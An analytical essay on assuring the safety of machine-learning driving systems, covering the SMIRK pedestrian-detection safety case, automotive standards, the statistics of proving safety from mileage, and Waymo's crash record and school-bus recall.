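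The National Academies compare the accuracy of machine learning with the requirements for safety-critical systems. The best image classifier they cite scores 97.0 percent on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, while safety-critical systems commonly require an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. They conclude that existing machine learning methods alone cannot close this gap.

The comparison gives a sense of scale, but the two figures measure different things. The 97 percent is a share of photographs, and confusing two breeds of dog counts as much as missing a person. An answer also appears to count as correct whenever the right label is among the classifier's five best guesses. EfficientNet, the network behind the figure, gets only about 84 percent right on its first guess. The 10⁻⁹ target is best known from civil aviation, where it is the highest acceptable probability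 of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. It applies to a whole function, including its backups.

A camera that takes 10 images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so an error rate of 3 percent would mean about 1,080 wrong labels an hour. Whether a wrong label leads to an accident depends on what the system mislabels, whether it labels the next image correctly and whether another sensor catches the error. Six independent checks that each failed 3 percent of the time would have a combined failure rate just below one in a billion, but checks that use different sensors may not be independent, because fog can degrade several sensors at once.

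### Scope and hazards

SMIRK's safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a written argument, and together the stages require 34 documents or other items of evidence.

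The first stage fixes what the case is about. The team kept SMIRK's operating domain very small so that they could finish the argument:

- a single-lane asphalt road with clear markings, through open green fields
- clear daytime weather with the sun overhead
- a maximum speed of 70 kilometres per hour and no other traffic
- at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 kilometres per hour

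SMIRK's radar detects an object ahead and estimates the time to collision. If that time is under 4 seconds, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to YOLOv5, a neural network that draws a box around any pedestrian it detects. A runtime monitor then compares the image with the training data, and a few fixed rules reject absurd results such as a flying pedestrian. If the detection passes these checks, SMIRK brakes at full power.

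In a hazard workshop, the team identified two ways SMIRK could hurt people. It could miss a pedestrian, which they rated as very severe but highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. It could also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking. They rated this as slightly less severe but almost uncontrollable, because the driver has no chance to counteract it.

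AMLAS covers only the learned component and takes the safety requirements for the whole system as given. SMIRK's safety case therefore lists the correctness of those requirements as an assumption, which the hazard workshop supports.

### Requirements, data and training

At the system level, SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. In the second stage of AMLAS, the team turned this into requirements for the learned component. The component must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the time to collision falls below 4 seconds, and it must reject input that does not resemble the training data. The team then added six performance requirements, most of them numerical, and four robustness requirements. One of the robustness requirements is that the component must identify pedestrians whatever their appearance.

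The required accuracy is 93 percent. Borg and colleagues took this number from an example in the AMLAS guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, who offer their examples only as clarification. Borg and colleagues report that they validated the threshold in a feasibility analysis and in system tests. These checks show that SMIRK can reach 93 percent and perform well in the simulator, but not that 93 percent keeps injuries acceptably rare. Hawkins and colleagues ask for explicit criteria for acceptable risk, based for instance on the performance of an existing system, but SMIRK's system-level requirement contains none.

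For the third stage, the team generated all its images in the simulator, which offers eight human figures: six adults in office or casual clothing, a boy and a male construction worker. Scripts put each figure through the same 616 scenarios. In most of them, the figure crosses the road from either side, at one of four speeds, seven angles and ten starting distances. Another 100 scenarios show spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders crossing the road, as examples of objects that should not trigger braking.

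The team used different figures for training, development testing and final verification. The training images showed two men, a woman and some cylinders. The developers' own tests used a different man and woman, with spheres and cones. The final verification images showed a woman in business clothes, the boy, the construction worker, cubes and pyramids. This is a stricter test than mixing all eight figures at random, because none of the people in the verification images appeared in training. However, this split left no children in the training images. The data set as a whole roughly matches the ages and sexes of pedestrians killed in Sweden, but the training portion does not.

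A simulator also limits the negative examples, which are the things a detector must learn to ignore. A simulated road contains only what the scripts put there, so someone must add the signs, shadows and animals that a real road would already have. Borg and colleagues had to add cylinders to the training images before the detector could distinguish simple shapes from people. They consider it an open question how to specify negative examples for simulated data.

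In the fourth stage, the team trained the detector and used development images to set its confidence threshold so that false positives would occur in 0.1 percent of images. The rate was twice as high on the verification images, which contained new people and new shapes.

### Verification and deployment results

Engineers who had taken no part in developing the model carried out the fifth stage, using 208,884 images. The main results were:

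| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| 2. Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| 3. False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| 4. Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

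The detector also placed every pedestrian it found within 13 centimetres of the true position. The limit was 50 centimetres. The verification engineers concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements.

That conclusion depends on which version of the fourth requirement is right. The specification allows at most 1 percent of five-image runs to contain more than one miss, but the test report uses a limit of 3 percent. One of the two figures is presumably a mistake. Under the 1 percent limit, the detector alone fails the third requirement and the detector with its monitor fails the fourth, so neither version of SMIRK meets the whole specification.

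A detection counts as correct only if the predicted box and the true box overlap by at least half of the total area they cover. A poorly fitting box around a distant child therefore counts as a false positive, even though braking would be right. About half of the detector's 330 false positives within 80 metres were children, and the rest were pyramids, all of which the monitor rejected.

For the deployment stage, the team tested the complete system in the simulator. The chosen variables allow 2,430 combinations of pedestrian, position, speed and angle. The team picked 25 of these so that every pair of values would occur together at least once, a common way to keep test suites small. Such a suite can miss problems that occur only when three particular conditions combine. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 tests and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a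 pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and SMIRK had barely slowed the car when it hit the pedestrian. Another 13 tests used simple shapes, and none caused ghost braking. The team repeated all 38 tests with random changes of up to 10 percent in the numerical settings, again successfully.

### One claim from hazard to test result

The second row of the table supports the claim that SMIRK rarely misses a nearby pedestrian. The argument for that claim has five steps, and people had to make a judgement at each.

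1. **Hazard.** The team judged that a driver could usually compensate for a missed pedestrian. This assumes that the driver is watching the road and has not come to rely on SMIRK.
2. **Component requirement.** The component must identify pedestrians once the time to collision is below 4 seconds. The team adopted this threshold from an earlier research system and checked it against braking distances.
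3. **Numerical limit.** The requirement to identify pedestrians in "all valid scenarios" becomes a limit of 7 percent on misses within 50 metres. Borg and colleagues say that earlier research inspired this limit, but they don't derive it from a tolerable number of injuries.
4. **Test.** A miss is an image that contains a pedestrian but for which the detector gives no box, or the monitor rejects the detection. Someone had to decide that three simulated figures could stand for all pedestrians in the operating domain.
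5. **Result.** The engineers counted 2,927 misses in 92,592 images, or 3.2 percent.

The result is good evidence that SMIRK misses fewer than 7 percent of images like these. It supports the claim about the hazard only as far as the first four judgements hold. The weakest of these is probably the choice of 7 percent as the limit, because even a perfect measurement could not show that missing 7 percent of images is acceptable.

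### The monitor and the construction worker

SMIRK's runtime monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into far fewer numbers and reconstructs it. It was trained on the same images as the detector, so it should reconstruct familiar input well and unfamiliar input badly. If the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the detection.

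The team needed several attempts to make this work. When they gave the autoencoder the whole camera image, it showed promise for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a simple shape on the road changed the error too little to be detected. They then used only the area around the detected object, stretched to the usual proportions of a pedestrian. Results at very close range remained so unreliable that SMIRK skips the check for objects less than 10 metres away.

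The monitor runs only after the detector has found a pedestrian, so it can prevent ghost braking but can't catch a pedestrian the detector missed. It also creates new misses when it wrongly rejects a real pedestrian, because SMIRK responds to a rejection by leaving the driver in control. Safety engineers call this a safe-fail design, but it is safe only if the driver reacts.

Within 80 metres, the monitor removed 307 false positives but added 2,762 misses, all of them within 50 metres, where there is least time to react. Misses of the construction worker rose from 54 to 2,600, while misses of the woman rose only from 74 to 87. This is probably because nobody in the training images was dressed like the construction worker.

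Borg and colleagues do not give the worker's miss rate within 50 metres, but it can be estimated at roughly 8 percent from their other figures, since each of the three people accounts for about a third of the images in that range. That is above the 7 percent limit, while the overall rate of 3.2 percent is below it because the monitor rarely rejected the woman or the boy. The limit formally applies to the average, but SMIRK is also required to detect pedestrians whatever their appearance. Borg and colleagues themselves applied the same limits separately to children, whom they called the most troublesome group, and found a miss rate of 0.81 percent within 50 metres.

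SMIRK also permanently rejects any object that the monitor has rejected once, so a single bad image can prevent it from braking for the worker at all. The danger is greatest at lower speeds, because a car approaching a stationary person at more than 45 kilometres per hour reaches the 4-second threshold over 50 metres away, where the monitor caused no extra misses.

The system tests were unlikely to reveal this. They included the worker in four scenarios, each repeated once with random changes, and SMIRK braked every time. A system that failed to brake for him in 8 percent of encounters would still have about an even chance of passing all eight tests.

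These results don't prove that SMIRK would be safer without the monitor. In the test images, the monitor added nine misses for every false positive it removed, but 97 percent of those images contained a pedestrian. On a real road, most objects ahead of a car might be something else. Error counts alone are not enough to calculate the expected harm with and without the monitor. A deployer would also need to know how often each kind of object appears and how much harm each kind of error does.

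### What the three automotive standards cover

Carmakers have three main international standards for questions like these. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning hazards caused by malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448, which engineers call SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. It also covers foreseeable misuse by drivers, but not deliberate attacks.

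Under ISO 21448, developers test the hazardous scenarios they know about and search for others, adding any they find to the known set. They stop when they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptably small. Borg and colleagues worked from a draft of this standard, which ISO published in final form in 2022.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for AI components, the quality and completeness of their data, design measures that limit the effects of errors, testing, and the evidence for a safety argument. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can issue with less consensus than a full standard requires.

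Suppose SMIRK fails to brake for a construction worker. ISO 26262 covers the failure if a faulty camera cable caused it, and ISO 21448 covers it if all the equipment worked but the monitor rejected the worker as unfamiliar. ISO/PAS 8800 helps determine whether the developers should have required people in work clothes in the training data. None of the three standards sets a maximum miss rate for all pedestrian detectors, so the developers still have to justify a number such as 7 percent.

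### Confirmation bias and confidence

Nancy Leveson, a system safety researcher at MIT, has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. People who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, whereas safety engineers traditionally look for ways it could be dangerous. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol plane, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined work on its safety case.

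One reply is to put counter-arguments, called defeaters, into the case itself. For each claim, the developers or their critics write down reasons why it might be false, and the case has to include answers to them. SMIRK's case has something close to this, a log of erroneous behaviour that AMLAS requires. The log covers partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and the monitor's trouble at close range, but it omits the construction worker, although the relevant numbers are in the team's own test results. A defeater such as "the monitor may reject pedestrians in unfamiliar clothing" would have prompted someone to look for those numbers.

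Another reply is independent review, and SMIRK had a good deal of it. Separate engineers did the verification, reviewers from the partner organizations formally inspected the requirements and the data specification, and the paper was peer reviewed. Independence did help, because the images held back for verification exposed a problem that had not shown up in the developers' own tests, where the monitor added only about 20 misses. But the verification engineers compared the overall results with the limits and passed the system. The National Academies would go further and have the verification team write its own data requirements. In SMIRK, both teams used images from a single data-generation campaign, so they had the same idea of what a pedestrian could look like. Publication was probably the most useful safeguard, since it lets anyone repeat the arithmetic.

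Another objection is that nobody knows how to measure the confidence a safety case deserves. The usual proposal is to give each claim a probability and combine the probabilities. If a conclusion needs ten independent claims and each is 95 percent likely to be true, the conclusion is about 60 percent likely. But figures like 95 percent are usually not based on a track record, and claims in the same case are seldom independent. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposed methods for quantifying confidence and showed that they can give implausible results.

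SMIRK's data show how easily such a number can mislead. If the 92,592 images within 50 metres were independent samples, the 95 percent confidence interval for the miss rate would be about 3.05 to 3.27 percent. But the images show only three people, whose individual miss rates range from less than half a percent to about 8 percent, so the interval is almost no guide to the miss rate for a fourth person. The system tests give a weaker but less misleading result. Even if the 50 tests with pedestrians were random samples of the operating domain, 50 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6 percent.

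Separate performance estimates for each situation are more informative than a single overall figure. The National Academies suggest dividing the operating domain into scenarios, setting stricter error limits where the harm would be worse, and collecting training data to meet each limit. They also want components to report their uncertainty about each input. When a component gives a 99 percent probability that a pedestrian is heading for one of several places, it should be right 99 percent of the time. SMIRK's test report already gives results for groups such as children and running pedestrians. Applying the limits to every group and distance, with the monitor switched on, would have revealed the construction worker case. This approach still depends on someone listing the right situations.

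### Driving models that follow instructions

The list of situations becomes much longer for a car that takes spoken or written instructions. Vision-language-action (VLA) models combine camera images and text in one system that outputs driving actions, often with an explanation in words. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the risk that a passenger tells the car to do something dangerous, such as reversing when someone is behind it. The same instruction may be harmless a minute later, so classifying it requires both the words and the scene.

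Conventional hazard analysis covers only what can go wrong. Yu and colleagues extend it to safe instructions and their expected outcomes, because a car that refused every instruction would never reach its destination. They provide one reusable argument template for the claim that a system rejects dangerous instructions and another for the claim that it accepts safe ones. They apply both to SimLingo, a driving model that runs in a simulator, in nine situations that include intersections, overtaking and reversing.

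These templates organize an argument, but most of the evidence still has to be found. Yu and colleagues give no test results for how often SimLingo accepts a dangerous instruction. The last step of their procedure is to search the system's documentation for evidence that suits each remaining claim. Leveson worries about this habit, and the procedure has no matching step to search for evidence against the claim.

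Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe a further difficulty with systems built on large general-purpose models. Developers often discover what such a model can do only after training it, and an outside supplier may change the model without notice. SMIRK's detector is a 14-megabyte file that anyone can download and retest, but a carmaker whose driving system depends on a supplier's model may have test results for a version that is no longer in the car. Lee and colleagues therefore propose linking the claims in a safety case to continuous measurements, so that a change in the model prompts a new evaluation.

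## Driverless taxis and the evidence from miles driven

SMIRK ran only in a simulator, so its developers had to infer the risk of injury from test images, whereas a company that runs driverless taxis can count actual injuries. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and it publishes its crash rates alongside those of human drivers. The strength of this evidence depends on how rare the harm is and on whether future driving resembles past driving.

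### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a fatal crash. If fatal crashes happen independently and at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−λn). Any rate that makes this chance smaller than 5 percent is hard to reconcile with the clean record. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. The 95 percent upper bound on the rate is therefore

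λ ≤ 3/n

If a fleet drives 100 million miles without a fatal crash, the statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its fatal crash rate at about 3 per 100 million miles. The true rate may be far lower, but the mileage record alone isn't enough to establish that.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the rule to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate on American roads was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. To bring the upper bound on its death rate down to that level, a fleet would need to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

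That mileage would show only that the cars are no worse than people. A single death during the test raises the 3 in the formula to 4.74 and the required distance to 435 million miles. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20 percent requires observing about 96 deaths, or driving 8.8 billion miles at the human rate, because the relative error of a count shrinks only as the square root of the count grows.

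Software engineers had met the same problem by 1993, when Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody could measure the reliability of life-critical software by testing it. By the rule of three, showing that software meets civil aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one test rig. Having separate teams write backup versions of a program does not avoid the problem, because confirming that the versions fail independently would take just as much testing.

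Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London reached a similar conclusion in the same year with a Bayesian argument. Someone who starts with no strong opinion about a system's failure rate, and then sees it run for t hours without failing, should give it a probability of t/(t + s) of surviving another s hours. They should therefore give it an even chance of surviving another t hours. Anyone who claims to be nearly certain that it will survive much longer than that must have had most of that confidence before the test.

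Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Strigini and others later developed, is a partial answer. An assessor can rarely defend a complete prior distribution for the failure rate, but may be able to defend one statement about it, such as "I am 90 percent sure that the rate is below ε". The method considers every prior distribution that fits the statement and uses the least favourable one. Let θ be the assessor's initial confidence that the rate is at most ε, and let p be the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. In the worst case, the good possibilities all sit exactly at ε and the bad ones sit just above p, where a clean record does least to separate them. After n clean miles, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is then at least

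θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

Let p be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε a tenth of that. The number of clean miles needed for 95 percent confidence depends heavily on where the assessor starts:

| Initial confidence that the cars are at least ten times safer than people | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 76 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 10% | 524 million |

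A well-supported safety case can thus replace a lot of driving. The reduction in miles is only as sound as the assessor's initial 90 percent confidence, which has to come from design analysis, simulation and track tests. An assessor who starts at 50 percent needs more miles than the rule of three gives.

### Waymo's crash rates and the human benchmarks

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a fleet can measure them sooner. Waymo reports these rates for its first 271.3 million driverless miles:

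| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Waymo crashes (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 3 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 183 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 80 |

The counts in the last column follow from the company's percentages and its estimates of crashes avoided. Three serious crashes is a small number, but chance cannot explain the gap between 3 and the 58 or so expected at the benchmark rate. The 95 percent interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 is less than a sixth of 58.

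The size of the advantage varies with the kind of crash. The fleet had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the rear-end crashes include those in which a human driver hit one of its cars from behind.

The company's researchers built the benchmarks from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven, counting only passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the counties where it operates. They then gave more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. They counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice in the benchmark, and a collision between a human and a Waymo counts once for Waymo. Dividing the number of crashes by total miles instead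 would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are, since the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

The researchers raised the benchmark for any injury to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 percent lower. The other two benchmarks have no such correction, so those comparisons probably make Waymo look worse than they should.

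The comparison still has limits. It includes little driving in snow, by Waymo or by humans, because the cities in question get little. The benchmark covers all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, and Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers alone. Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, although the airbag figures, which do not depend on anyone being inside, show a similar reduction. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, such as two other cars colliding while avoiding a Waymo that stopped abruptly, though police data treat human drivers the same way.

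The benchmarks on Waymo's page do not adjust for the time of day. Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, summarizes a company study of 127 million miles that makes this adjustment. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates are two to five times the average on weekdays and up to six times at weekends. The share of driving done overnight is about four times as large for Waymo as for people. Compared with a benchmark matched for both time and place, Waymo had 359 fewer injury crashes than expected, and 189 of that difference came between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

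Nearly all of this analysis comes from Waymo itself. Peer reviewers have examined the method, most recently for *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covers the first 56.7 million miles and finds no crash type in which Waymo did significantly worse than people. The crash reports come from a public database to which the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires companies to report, and anyone can download the rest of the data from Waymo. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* mentions two independent analyses, by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI, that also support the claim. An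 error large enough to erase an 82 percent difference seems unlikely.

### How fatal crashes enter the count

Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, but it has not shown that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. It reports no separate figure for deaths. Instead, it counts any fatal crash under "serious injury or worse", whether the victim was in the Waymo, in another vehicle or on foot, and regardless of who caused the crash. The company says it needs more miles before a figure for deaths alone could be statistically significant.

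The rule of three applies only to a record with no events, and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. In December 2025 Wilkins wrote in *Waymo’s Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses* that the company had yet to cause a human death. Both statements can be true, but the human benchmark includes drivers who were not at fault, so the matching count for Waymo is all the fatal crashes its cars were in. Counting only the deaths Waymo caused would mean removing blameless drivers from the human figures as well.

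If driverless taxis had no fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on their fatal crash rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, the same as the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used. One fatal crash would raise the bound to 1.75, and two would raise it to 2.3.

The national rate is also a poor benchmark for a service in a few cities. It is based on deaths, whereas Waymo's method counts vehicles involved in a fatal crash. According to Awan, drivers on surface streets in Memphis are in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as those in Boston, and across 50 urban areas the fatal-crash rate on surface streets is 2.3 times that on freeways. The number of miles a fleet needs as evidence of safety therefore depends on where it drives.

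### One crash rate for many versions of the software

The rule of three uses a constant λ, which describes one system under stable conditions, but Waymo changes its software often and adds together the miles from all versions. The company points out that safety researchers routinely pool data this way, for example across emergency braking systems from several manufacturers, and that splitting the data would weaken each part statistically. It also notes that most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown so quickly.

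Pooled data across versions show whether Waymo's service has so far caused fewer injuries than human drivers would have. They support a forecast for the current version only if it is about as safe as the average of its predecessors. The fleet was covering about two million miles a week in October 2025, so a release in use for eight weeks would drive about 16 million. If that release doubled the rate of injury crashes, the pooled rate to June 2026 would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.71 per million miles. If it drove the 16 million miles without a serious injury, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.19 per million, just under the human benchmark of 0.21, so two months of driving by a large fleet is barely enough to show that one release is no worse than people at avoiding serious injuries.

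Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, argues that the pooled record is falsely reassuring for this reason. His evidence in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* comes from a release deployed in autumn 2025 that made the cars worse at something they had apparently done properly before.

### Cars that passed stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children, because children may cross in front of the bus, where drivers cannot see them. The bus signals drivers to stop with flashing red lights and a stop sign that swings out from its side.

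On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo came out of a side street in Atlanta towards the right side of a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued past the extended stop sign on the other side. A television station broadcast a video of the incident. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October and judged that similar incidents had probably already happened, given how many miles the fleet was driving.

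The school district in Austin, Texas, had cameras on all 519 of its buses. It told Waymo about a series of violations, and on 5 November the company replied that it had updated its software. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter dated 20 November, reported 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. Five had happened after Waymo's reply. In one of those, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

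Waymo refused. Wilkins quotes the district's police chief as saying that the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo considered its latest fixes sufficient. According to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the updates had made the cars better than human drivers in this situation, but he gave no rates for the cars or for human drivers.

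Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its software has features to keep a car from obstructing priority vehicles, which include school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car already yielding to a stopped bus as obstructing it, and make the car drive on to clear the path. The features were older, but they caused this behaviour only after the release reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

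Waymo's engineers found the problem in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. A company safety committee approved a fix on 30 October, outside the normal release schedule, and it reached all cars between 5 and 17 November. Some of the five late violations in the district's letter may therefore have involved cars still running the old software.

The stated cause may not explain every case. Waymo linked 12 citations to this behaviour, so at least seven of the district's 19 cases were not among them. Koopman says that in many of the videos the car did not visibly stop or even slow down, which doesn't fit an explanation in which cars stop and then move again.

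The violations continued after the fix. In early December, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours of tests with two Waymo cars, and two or three more violations followed. By the middle of January 2026, the district's total had reached 24, an increase of five in about five school weeks. The earlier rate would have produced seven or eight. Even at that rate, five or fewer violations would occur by chance about one time in four, so it is unclear from those weeks whether the fix helped.

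The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported that the board had added another Austin incident, on 25 March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take one to two years.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that most of the incidents known to the agency happened after the fix. The district's count to mid-January does not show a majority after the fix, so NHTSA must know of later incidents or incidents elsewhere. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop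 signs* reported that the agency also wants to find out what caused the incidents after the fix.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Austin had roughly 20 weeks of school between the end of March and early November. By the rule of three, no citations in 20 weeks puts the upper bound on the rate at 0.15 a week, a tenth of the rate in the autumn of 2025. That would be good evidence of a real improvement if the cars met as many buses as before, the cameras worked as before and the software did not change much during that period. A violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and decides to issue a ticket, and buses in other cities may have no cameras.

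### Why total mileage is the wrong denominator

When the school bus violations in Austin became public, Waymo stressed its overall record, including a rate of injury crashes with pedestrians one-twelfth that of human drivers. Even if that rate is exactly right, it is almost no evidence of safety around school buses. Drivers spend very little of each year near a loading bus, and crashes there are a tiny part of all pedestrian crashes. Waymo could be several times worse than human drivers around buses without noticeably changing its overall rate.

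The crash statistics could not have revealed the problem, because none of the reported violations involved a collision. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, and driving past a bus's stop sign without touching anyone does not count as a crash. A television video and the buses' cameras brought the Atlanta and Austin incidents to public attention.

Dividing Austin's 1.5 violations a week by the fleet's two million miles gives less than one per million miles. A more useful denominator is the number of times a Waymo met a stopped bus with its signals on. NHTSA requested a similar figure in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which requires Waymo to state how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Publicly, Waymo has said only that it safely handles "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", as Carrier Management (2026) and Education Week (2026) both reported. If the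 true figure were 3,000 a week, and Austin had 8 percent of them in line with its share of the fleet's miles, the cars there would have broken the law in about one encounter in 160. The proportion could be higher, because some of those encounters may have been with buses that were not loading.

Nobody has published a matching figure for human drivers. Waymo's 24 violations are a small share of the roughly 7,000 illegal passes the district recorded, but Koopman divides violations by the number of vehicles. He puts Waymo's Austin fleet at 200 cars, so its violations equal 12 percent of the fleet, against about 1 percent for the city's private cars. This comparison is unfair to Waymo, because a taxi spends much more of the day on the road than a private car and meets more buses. His comparison of what happens after a ticket is stronger. About 98 percent of the people who received one in the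 first semester did not get a second, whereas Waymo's cars, which all run the same software, repeated the offence for months.

Waymo also argued in the recall report that its cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. This claim concerns the chance of harm per violation, and the evidence for it is thin. The 24 cases in Austin and at least six in Atlanta involved no collisions, but by the rule of three, 30 passes without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to one in ten.

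The decision on the district's request to halt service during school hours depends on the unknown probability that an illegal pass ends in a serious injury. A halt would also add some risk, since some passengers would travel with human drivers instead. Suppose it moved 100,000 miles a week to average drivers. In Austin, they have 0.17 serious crashes per million miles and Waymo has had none, so the halt would cause about 0.017 extra serious crashes a week. It would prevent 1.5 illegal passes a week. On these assumptions, the halt reduces serious injuries if more than about one pass in 90 would end in one. Thirty passes without a serious injury are too few to tell whether the rate is one in ten, one in 90 or one in a thousand. Waymo's confidence in its own estimate may have been justified, but the public data did not support it, and the risk of error fell on children who had not chosen to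 take it.

Waymo could also have restricted its cars without halting them completely. Koopman proposes that it should have removed loading buses from its operating domain until it had a proven fix. The cars could have avoided known bus routes at the scheduled times, or treated every stationary school bus as if it were loading. These limits would have moved far fewer miles to human drivers than a complete halt, which would have lowered the threshold for a worthwhile restriction.

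A few months later, Waymo did restrict its service for a different hazard. After incidents around construction zones, it limited freeway driving until it had found and addressed the causes, according to its account in a recall report published by NHTSA (2026). It began updating the cars on 16 June and returning them to freeways on 25 June. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another recall, made because a car that met flooding on a faster road might slow down but not stop. Floods, like school buses, are too rare to have much effect on a crash rate averaged over all driving.

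### Accidents without a broken component

Engineers have traditionally explained accidents as chains of failures, in which a part breaks or a person makes a mistake, and the safeguard against it also fails. On that view, engineers make a system safer by making its parts more reliable. Nancy Leveson, whose criticism of safety cases appeared in the discussion of SMIRK, argues that this misses many accidents in complex systems, because parts that all behave as their designers intended can still interact dangerously.

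Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a program, a person or an organization, acts on a process according to its internal model of that process, which it updates from feedback. If the model is wrong, an accident can happen even when nothing is broken. In STPA, her method of hazard analysis, the analyst takes each control action and asks how it could be dangerous. The controller might fail to take the action, take it when it should not, take it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long.

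A car facing a loading school bus needs to stay stopped, and the danger described in the recall is that it starts moving too soon. The rules for yielding to school buses and for not obstructing them were both sensible, and the new prediction method was presumably an improvement in other situations. But together they made the car drive past children to get out of the way of a bus that was not trying to move. Each feature could have passed a test on its own. An analyst using STPA would have asked in advance what could make the car stop waiting, and the rule about obstruction is a plausible answer.

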